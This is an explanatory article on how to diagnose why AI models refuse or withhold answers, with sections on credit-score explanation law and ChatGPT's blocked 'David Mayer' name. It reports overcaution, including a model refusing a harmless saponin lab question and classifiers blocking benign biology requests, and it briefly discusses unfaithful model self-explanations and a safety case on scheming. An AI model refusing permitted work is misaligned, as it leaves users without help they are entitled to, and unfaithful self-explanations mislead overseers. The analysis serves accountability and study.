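# Explaining and diagnosing the outputs of AI models for users, regulators and courts

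## What it means to explain a model's output

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of what caused the model to give or withhold it. People ask for explanations when a credit model turns them down, when a chatbot refuses to answer a question or repeats a song lyric, and when an AI agent, a program that lets a model act on a computer by itself, does damage. They usually then ask whether the same thing can happen again. Researchers in explainable AI build methods for producing these explanations.

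A single output can leave much unexplained, as a case from September 2026 shows. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA before they look for microbes. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Quick and Bede Constantinides on bede.im, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, wrote the report, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Quick graded the finished reports between 60% and 85%.

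Quick would want to know what in the request triggered the refusal and whether different wording would avoid it. A company building a laboratory assistant on Opus 5.5 needs to know which component blocked the answer and whether it can do anything about that component. A regulator would ask how often this happens to legitimate users, when it started, and whether Anthropic can reproduce it. If a customer sued over a service it paid for but didn't receive, a judge would ask what evidence supports the company's account and whether the customer's own expert can check it.

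### Where a cause can lie

The first place to look for the cause of an output is the user's prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested such methods on refusals of harmless requests. SHAP, which borrows Shapley values from game theory, was the most accurate, but it sometimes missed the tokens that triggered a refusal. Rewording the prompt still led models to answer more of the harmless requests.

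But the model's input includes more than what the user types. The operator of a service can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's message and is normally hidden from the user. Many services also add documents, search results or notes from earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns that the company's automated checks cover all of this material, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. When a request is refused for asking a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, tells developers to look for the wording responsible in system prompts and tool descriptions. Quick's request ran inside a program that could search for and open papers, so a sentence in somebody else's paper could in principle have been the trigger.

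An output filter is a separate program that blocks or changes what a model produces. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine both the request and the answer. Its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin around its more capable model, Claude Fable 5, within which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely benign. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, while Opus 5 has looser ones, so the filter is the most likely cause in the saponin case.

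Filters can also be hidden from users. In the system card for Fable 5, the safety document published with the model in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safeguards would weaken some answers about frontier AI development without the user being told. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised after an outcry and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Under the original policy, a user who got a poor answer could not have known whether it had been deliberately weakened or was an ordinary mistake.

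A refusal can also come from the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. The two kinds of refusal look much alike in the output. Inside the models, they share a mechanism that commits the model to refusing, and later layers then specify the grounds. Some researchers go further and look for circuits, small parts of the network that they think produce a particular behaviour.

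A model's weights are shaped by its training data, the examples it learned from, and by reward signals, the scores used during training to make some answers more likely than others. Training data attribution tries to estimate which examples made a given output more likely. Filters can also be shaped by training. Anthropic wrote rules for its biology classifier, produced training data from them and trained the classifier on that data, so a blocked output may be traceable to a specific written rule.

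Finally, a model's output depends partly on chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the response changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Constantinides complains that Opus refused to say what a *k*-mer is (a short DNA sequence of fixed length) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Sampling might explain that difference, but so might an inconsistent filter boundary or an unannounced update.

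### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, separates local explanations, which cover a single result, from global ones, which describe how a model works across all its results. Anthropic's help page gives a global explanation, listing virology, toxicology and molecular design as areas in which Opus 5.5 hands requests over to Opus 5. The list could be accurate and still not explain the saponin refusal, because breaking open cells with a detergent doesn't clearly belong to any of the three areas. A complete account of Quick's refusal would be a local explanation, and it would not show a regulator how many other biologists have the same problem.

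An explanation is faithful if it identifies the factors that actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. It can have either property without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses this distinction especially for language models, because they write fluent, persuasive explanations of their own answers, and treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. As evidence of the practical danger, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

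One way to catch an unfaithful explanation is to derive a prediction from it and check whether it holds. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that explained its choice in a driving dilemma. When the genders of the pedestrians were swapped, the model chose to swerve, contrary to the reasons it had given. On average, though, reading the explanations helped a second model predict the first one's behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong. A model's explanation of its own output therefore deserves some weight, but not enough to settle a contested case.

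*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets out a general requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Some explanation methods fail such a check immediately because they return the same explanation after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. The paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, which fits the saponin case. When a classifier stops a request, Anthropic's developer interface can return the label "bio" and a sentence about biological harm. This explanation faithfully identifies the kind of filter that fired, but not the words that triggered it. For some refusals, the label is empty.

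A blocked answer and a trained reluctance to answer can look identical on the screen, so collecting more refusals of the same kind may not help an investigator tell them apart. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) set out the reason formally in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. If two incompatible explanations imply exactly the same observations, an investigator cannot decide between them by gathering more of those observations, and needs either a different kind of evidence or an assumption that rules one of them out.

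### Changing one factor

The basic way to get a different kind of evidence is to intervene by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed and running the model again.

Suppose an investigator suspects that the word "lysis" in Quick's prompt caused the refusal. The investigator first runs the recorded request repeatedly, say twenty times, to learn how often the model refuses. The investigator then replaces the word with a neutral phrase, keeps the system prompt, retrieved documents, filter, weights and sampling settings the same, and runs the new prompt another twenty times. If refusals fall from nearly all runs to nearly none, the word made a difference. This finding is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the output.

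The repetition matters because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. In Larsen's data, one request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 runs. At those rates, someone who ran the prompt once before an edit and once after it would see two different results more than half the time, even if the edit had no effect.

Holding the rest fixed is difficult, because a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most likely token. Horace He and colleagues ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The outputs varied because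 the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on other users' traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. After the team rewrote the routines so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts matched, though the model ran more slowly.

Which version of the test someone can run depends on their access to the model. Users can change little besides their own words, while an operator can also change the system prompt and the documents. Only the provider of a closed model can switch off its filter or restore retired weights. Quick could compare Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, but both the weights and the filter differ between them, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

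The test can also miss causes when either one would have been enough. If the filter and the model's own training would each have produced a refusal, removing only one still leaves a refusal, and an investigator who tests them one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

### What each audience needs

A person affected by a model's output needs enough of an explanation to understand what happened and dispute it. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, call such explanations actionable and contestable, and observe that companies have more incentive to serve the professionals who use a system than the people it is used to judge. In some settings the law gives the affected person a right to reasons. Even a provider willing to explain an output may withhold some details. Anthropic, for example, wants its classifiers to withstand attempts to get around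 them, and a list of the words that trigger a block would help people do that.

Developers need to know a cause they can fix. If the problem is a line in their own system prompt, they can delete it. The bare label "bio" is somewhat useful to them, because they can send the request to another model. A more detailed scientific account, such as which layers in the network specify the grounds for refusing, would help the company that trains the model but hardly anyone who builds on it.

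A regulator mainly needs a record from which someone else can reproduce the result. Such records are often missing. Piernot and Jankov (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that corporate systems tend to log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or any later processing. Several firms may each hold part of the record. By the time someone contests the decision, it may be impossible to determine which configuration produced it.

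One remedy is an update record, a dated account of a change to a model or its safeguards, with the reason for the change and the tests made. The ICO's checklist asks organisations to log each update, how the version changed and how the change affects outputs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, calling for a chronological ledger that exposes tampering and shows who approved each change and on what conditions. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that without such a record, the model in the compliance file may not be the one customers are using. An update record alone does not show which version produced a given output. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes recording the version in a separate entry for every use of a model, along with the model's state at the time if it keeps learning.

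Anthropic's announcement about Fable 5, dated 7 August 2026, is a fair public example of an update record. The company gives its reason (too many harmless requests were blocked), describes the change (rewritten rules, new training data and a retrained classifier) and reports that, in testing, about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model. It is vaguer about the other half of the test, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

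A court needs evidence that the other side can test. This requires access to the system or a faithful copy of it, and someone who can interpret the results. Mansi and colleagues cite research on public defenders who struggled to build a case against forensic software even when they had evaluations of its performance, partly because they could not tell how such software is developed and used. They also cite findings that judges do not find counterfactual explanations intuitive, which is a difficulty for the change-one-factor test because it produces explanations of this kind.

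### From one output to an exclusion claim

An exclusion claim is the claim that a system no longer produces a given behaviour under stated conditions. In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that needless refusals had become rarer but conceded that some would remain, so it did not make an exclusion claim about them.

One output is enough to prove that a behaviour exists. Quick's refusal establishes that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards, can refuse a harmless question about saponin, whatever the cause and however rarely it happens. An exclusion claim, by contrast, covers every input within its conditions, including every wording, retrieved document and random draw. Explaining one output is not enough to establish such a claim. If Anthropic found that "lysis" had tripped the classifier and retrained it on that word, a synonym might still trip it.

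Testing can narrow the gap, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates by how much. Take two hypotheses about a model: that it produces a harmful output at rate *p*, or at some lower, acceptable rate *q*. A run of *n* independent test prompts without a single harmful output multiplies the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis by

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))ⁿ

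A widely used test set has 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on that set multiplies the odds by about 0.07, which is strong reassurance. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by 0.77, which is little change. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts when *p* is 1% and about 100,000 when *p* is 0.0014%. These figures hold only if the test prompts resemble what real users will send.

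Kaur also argues that people often overstate how much stronger a failure is as evidence than a clean run. The difference is large only when the question is whether the system *can* produce the behaviour. In that case, a reproduced failure is close to decisive, while a clean run is almost no evidence against a rare behaviour. When the question is how *often* the behaviour occurs, a clean run can outweigh a single failure, provided the behaviour would be fairly common if it were present at all.

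For some simple programs, no finite number of tests can rule out a failure. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that answers promptly on every input except one number, on which it runs forever. Whatever finite set of numbers a tester tries, that number could be outside the set. Another version counts down before it does something forbidden, and the countdown can be longer than any time limit the tester picks. The proof does not apply directly to commercial models, because they accept inputs of limited length, but there are still far too many possible prompts for anyone to try them all.

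Exclusion claims therefore need support from something besides tests. If the claim is only that a certain string of characters never reaches the user's screen, a reviewer can read the code of the filter that deletes it and confirm that every output passes through that filter. Broad claims about what a model is unable to do can't be checked this way. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its overseers would reject. Outside reviewers objected that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that such tests could be enough. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), traditional safety engineering supports a claim of absence with several kinds of evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

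## Credit scores: telling a refused applicant why

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her dispute with Dun & Bradstreet reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts. The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), identifies her only as CK.

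CK first went to Austria's data protection authority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them, and the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that the information was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that its method gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. She then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

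The information CK received included a score showing very good credit standing. But the operator had refused her based on a different assessment, which rated her unable to afford €10 a month. However clearly the company explained the first score, it would not have faithfully explained the refusal.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert said she needed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. She also needed a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

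### What the Court required

In February 2025 the CJEU held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Because of the word "actually", the explanation is legally required to be faithful. The Court applied this requirement to the two conflicting scores. If the real assessment differed from the one CK saw, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real one, and CK can also ask to see that credit profile.

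A company would not satisfy the GDPR by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process, because most people could not follow either. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for them. A company also can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision.

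The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to state how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. This procedure also gives someone outside the company a chance to compare the explanation with the model. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

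Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, doubt that the right to an explanation will work well everywhere. Judges and data protection officials often lack the expertise to tell whether an explanation captures what a model did. In Germany, people must enforce the right in the civil courts, where a confidentiality order can keep a secret from outsiders but not from the opposing party. The paper proposes a neutral intermediary that would hold the lender's model and data and write the explanations.

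### Dividing a score among its causes

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 600 points if her file shows neither a late payment nor a newly opened account. She gets 520 with only the late payment, 580 with only the new account, and 470 with both. The late payment alone lowers her score by 80 points and the new account alone by 20, but together they lower it by 130. She loses the extra 30 points only because she has both.

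Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains among its members, can also divide those 30 points between the factors. The calculation adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes to the score. The late payment lowers the score by 80 points if it comes first (600 to 520) and by 110 if it comes second (580 to 470). The new account lowers it by 20 if it comes first and by 50 if it comes second.

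Late payment: (−80 − 110) / 2 = −95

New account: (−20 − 50) / 2 = −35

The shares add up to −130, the whole gap, and each factor is assigned half of the 30 extra points. Two factors have only two orders to average, but twelve have about 479 million, so SHAP, the most widely used program of this kind, uses shortcuts or samples.

A Shapley share always measures a difference from some baseline, and here the baseline was an applicant with a clean file. In practice, lenders usually compare an applicant with the average of a group, known as the background data. Changing the group changes the shares, even though the applicant, the model and her 470 points stay the same:

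| Comparison group | Average score of group | Late payment | New account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has a clean file | 600 | −95 | −35 |
| Half have a new account, none a late payment | 590 | −102.5 | −17.5 |
| Everyone has a new account, none a late payment | 580 | −110 | 0 |
| Everyone has a late payment, none a new account | 520 | 0 | −50 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but the new account disappears from the explanation in the third row because it does not distinguish the applicant from the people in the comparison group. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could exploit this by choosing a comparison group that hides the influence of a sensitive characteristic such as gender. This could also happen by accident, and an applicant who sees only the shares could not tell. A lender should therefore name the comparison group along with the shares.

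The background data are usually other people's files, and the GDPR limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes. A lender may therefore have to show that explaining a score is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data.

### What would have changed the answer

Now suppose the lender approves anyone with at least 550 points. Without the late payment, the applicant would have scored 580 and got the loan. Removing only the new account would have raised her score to 520, and the lender would still have refused her. These are counterfactual explanations. They show whether a change to her record would have changed the decision, which the shares do not show.

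Removing the late payment would raise her score from 470 to 580, because it would also remove the extra penalty for having both faults. Adding the late payment's share of 95 points to 470 gives only 565, so the shares are not reliable forecasts. If the pass mark were 570, someone who relied on them would wrongly tell her that a clean payment record would not have been enough.

One weakness of counterfactuals is that there are usually many of them. Bauer and colleagues give the example of Bob, who scores 640 when he needs 700. He could pass by raising his annual income from 40,000 to 60,000, by keeping the same income and cutting his use of available credit from 85% to 30%, or by having fewer new accounts and a longer credit history. DiCE, a program that generates such alternatives, looks for changes that are small, differ from one another and reverse the model's decision. Somebody still has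 to choose which to show Bob. A bank might prefer those that put the responsibility on him and leave out one that exposed an unlawful factor.

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal, or to do better next time, therefore gets more from a counterfactual. Attributions are more useful to a developer or supervisor, because averaging them over thousands of applicants can reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, and counterfactuals for single cases don't combine to show this.

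According to Bauer and colleagues, a German court, the Regional Court of Bayreuth, took a middle course in 2025 when it ordered a credit bureau to disclose what the score would have been without each individual piece of data. The invented applicant would have scored 580 without the late payment and 520 without the new account. The bureau can't pick the flattering items, since it has to report on all of them. But it still has to decide how the model should treat a missing item, so some of the baseline problem remains.

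### A model simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, criticizes explanations that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. The simpler model can't match the original in every case, because if it did, the lender could use it instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision the original didn't make.

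Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as a credit file, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data carefully. Many models may fit such data almost equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did.

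Her first argument has less force against counterfactuals. A lender finds them by running the real model on altered data, so each one is true of that model. The problem is choosing which ones to give the applicant. Bauer and colleagues contest her second argument. They expect creditworthiness to depend on many interacting factors, and so expect complex models to predict it better in many cases. Simple models can also group borrowers with very different risks, which hurts young adults and recent migrants with short credit histories.

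SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, is now trying a readable score on most of the country's adults. It holds data on about 68 million people. Huertas describes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* how SCHUFA replaced about 250 data points with twelve criteria on 17 March 2026. It awards points for each criterion and adds them up to a total between 100 and 999.

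Payment defaults carry the most weight. According to SCHUFA, someone with no default on file gets 264 points. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100 points, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. While a default is outstanding, SCHUFA calculates no score and instead tells the enquiring company about the debt. SCHUFA also gives 117 points to people who haven't applied for a current account or credit card in the past year, and no points to people who have made three or more applications. It counts several applications within 28 days as one.

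The order in which factors are counted doesn't matter because the points add up. A default settled a year ago lowers the score by 129 points compared with a clean record, whatever else is in the file, so its Shapley share against a clean record equals the points the person would gain without it. People who have a list of the points can work out the counterfactuals themselves.

There is little public evidence on whether this clarity made the score less accurate. Huertas relays SCHUFA's statement that the new score predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this, but gives no error rates. SCHUFA reported that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, while 9% move up and 8% move down. Those figures measure how closely the new score agrees with the old one, and both could be wrong about the same people, so the figures can't settle the dispute between Rudin and her critics.

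### The score on the screen and the score in use

SCHUFA presents the new score as the first that consumers and companies both see. But it reports that only about 25% of the companies that used the older industry scores had switched when the new one launched, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to be using the new score by the end of 2026. The transition runs until the end of 2028 because banks generally need to involve their supervisor before they change.

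Until then, an applicant can have the same problem as CK and look up a readable score that played no part in the refusal. An investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA also runs other models, including a separate score for mortgages (summarised in Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). SCHUFA has rejected the charge that it is less open than it claims (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). Regional banks also add their own factors, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, so even the SCHUFA score that the bank used may explain only part of a refusal.

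Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from March to May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). People reported that their rating fell when SCHUFA changed its scoring system, although their finances had not changed. Some asked SCHUFA for the reason and received only general remarks about the method. One man had to pay for an official certificate to correct the recorded date of his move into his home. The federation selected these cases because they were striking and warns that they do not indicate how common such problems are.

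Other complainants understood the criteria but objected to them. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. Customers lost points for switching to cheaper providers. A 22-year-old objected that the score treats the normal circumstances of young people as a risk. According to the consumer finance site Biallo, SCHUFA does not count age as a criterion. However, SCHUFA gives up to 69 points for the age of a person's oldest bank contract, which must be 20 years old to earn the maximum.

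A readable score lets people raise such objections but doesn't resolve them. People can see that an old bank contract earns 69 points, but not the statistics that justify the number. In slides for a German law conference, Blasek (2025) asked whether this leads "from one black box into the next".

German courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA must explain. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside earlier rulings on the question and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

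### The reasons US lenders must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice, which must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender can't merely say that her score was too low. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, whereas the GDPR right that CK used covers only automated decisions.

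The notice can be very short. Regulation B's sample form lists 23 reasons and leaves space for another, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the result. The invented applicant might read "late payment" and "recently opened account" and never learn that only the late payment changed the result.

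Regulation B's official commentary also lets the lender choose the baseline. One method it accepts is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants as the baseline. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how this applies to AI. The first, in 2022, said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders to tick a reason on the sample form only if it accurately described why they had refused. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn!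 Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The circulars were policy statements about existing law, so withdrawing them did not remove the duty. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, as does the official commentary, which is not on the withdrawal list. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* still showed the sample forms in August 2026. A lender that gives a false principal reason would still break the rule, but applicants can no longer cite current CFPB guidance that applies the rule to complex models.

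### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

CK's right was against the company that calculated her score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right against the organisation that uses an AI system to make a decision, which in her case would be the phone operator. That organisation must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies if a human made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

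The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of its rules. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including the technical file that providers must keep, to 2 December 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that defines which systems are high-risk is in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until that provision applies.

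## Refusals and blocked names: finding what withheld an answer

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. When someone asked who he was, the chatbot began an answer, stopped partway, erased the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024).

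Many people guessed that David Mayer de Rothschild, a film producer from the banking family, had asked OpenAI to remove his name. He told the *Guardian* that he had not, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally. Others thought the blocked name was that of a historian who died in 2023, whom officials had once confused with a terrorist using the same name.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". The privacy explanation was plausible, but by OpenAI's later account it wasn't why this name had failed. Neither statement identified the tool or explained why it had flagged the name.

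OpenAI lifted the block within days, but by then users had found others. 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, produced the same errors. ChatGPT had earlier invented a sexual harassment claim against Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the practice to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had been to prison for bribery. OpenAI settled that dispute by agreeing to filter the false statements. Ars Technica concluded that the other names were probably blocked because of similar complaints. Turley's case fits that explanation, but ChatGPT could name Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue OpenAI for defamation, without any error.

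### Diagnosing a missing answer

An answer can be missing because of a technical fault, a filter, a system prompt, a trained refusal or a lack of knowledge. The Mayer case shows how to tell these causes apart.

A technical fault is the easiest cause to check for. An overloaded server or a dropped connection affects unrelated requests too, and usually clears up when the user tries again. ChatGPT failed consistently on Mayer's name, whatever the context, but handled similar names normally. This rules out an ordinary outage but not a mistake inside a filter, which is what OpenAI eventually described.

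A user can test whether missing knowledge is the cause by supplying the information. If a model can't say when someone was born, the user can paste in a short biography and ask again. Ars Technica describes a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. ChatGPT would have failed at this task even though it requires no facts about him.

System prompts and trained refusals both change what the model writes. The model usually declines the request in a sentence or two, and the wording tends to vary between runs. Neither mechanism easily explains why finished text disappeared from the screen and the chat session ended, so something outside the model must have removed the text.

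The blocked names also caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers use to send requests from their own software, or in the Playground, its test site for developers. If those services ran the same model as ChatGPT, the model's training can't have been the cause. ChatGPT could have added either a filter or a system prompt, so this comparison alone doesn't show which was responsible, but together with the erased text it makes a filter by far the most likely explanation.

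After a joint investigation with three provincial authorities, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported in May 2026 that OpenAI keeps a blocklist of personal information, such as names, that the company has verified as belonging to people who asked for a correction. One filter checks users' prompts for blocked items and another checks ChatGPT's answers. The report's description of these filters doesn't explain how Mayer's name was flagged.

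Sometimes the user can't see the trigger. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put Mayer's name in faint lettering inside a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A user would not have found the cause by rewording the question.

A refusal in the model's own words is harder to diagnose, because a system prompt, a trained refusal and missing knowledge can all produce one. Users can narrow down the cause with matched prompts like those Son and colleagues built to study refusals. One of their templates is a question about how to find someone's phone number. In one version the person doesn't exist, so the model can't know the answer, and in another the person is real but the number is private. Each version has a control with the same wording but a target the model can properly help with. If the model answers the controls and declines only when the person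 is real and the number is private, the obstacle is probably a privacy rule. The test can't show whether that rule comes from training or from a system prompt, but an operator can find out by removing its own system prompt and asking again.

An operator's estimate of how often its service refuses can depend on how it detects refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic methods against 50 hand-labelled responses from a reasoning model. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found 36% of the refusals, while a classifier built for safety checks found 84%.

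Users, operators and developers can each run different checks:

| Possible cause | User | Operator | Developer of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical fault | Repeat the request and try unrelated ones | Check error codes and the provider's status page | Read the server logs |
| Filter | Watch for erased text or a fixed message, and try similar names | Send the same request by another route and read any label that comes back | Read the filter's log, or rerun the request without the filter |
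| System prompt | Try another service that uses the same model | Remove its own instructions one at a time | Do the same for its own products |
| Trained refusal | Reword the request and compare matched versions | Send the request with no system prompt | Rerun the request without filters and examine the activations |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the facts and ask again | Add a document that contains the facts | Search the training data |

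Even the developer may struggle with the last of these. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its training data has no index of people. Searching it for one person takes custom-built software and a lot of computing power, and a match on a common name may refer to someone else.

### What companies tell the user

With a clear notice, users could skip most of this work. In 2024, ChatGPT showed one of two messages when it reached a blocked name. "I'm unable to produce a response" is consistent with all five causes. "There was an error generating a response" suggests a technical fault, so a user who believed it would keep trying.

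Anthropic now tells people more than that about its biology filters, through a published list of subject areas and a "bio" label. A developer who receives the label at least knows that a filter intervened. When the label is empty, the developer still has to run tests to find out what withheld the answer.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists the promises OpenAI made to the Canadian regulators. OpenAI will warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that OpenAI may train on their chats, and it will make exported data easier to read. None of these promises requires ChatGPT to tell users that a filter has blocked a name. A notice that someone's name is on a privacy blocklist would reveal that the person had complained, which is an argument for saying little. But ChatGPT could still say that a filter had stopped the answer without giving the reason.

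OpenAI has also promised to test safeguards meant to make its models refuse requests for the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, unless those relatives are public figures themselves. This may lead to more refusals, and unless they are clearly worded, users may find it hard to tell whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't have one.

### What happens inside a model that refuses

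When the model itself declines to answer, researchers who have its weights can look for the cause in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. They treat each set of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular pattern of change in the numbers.

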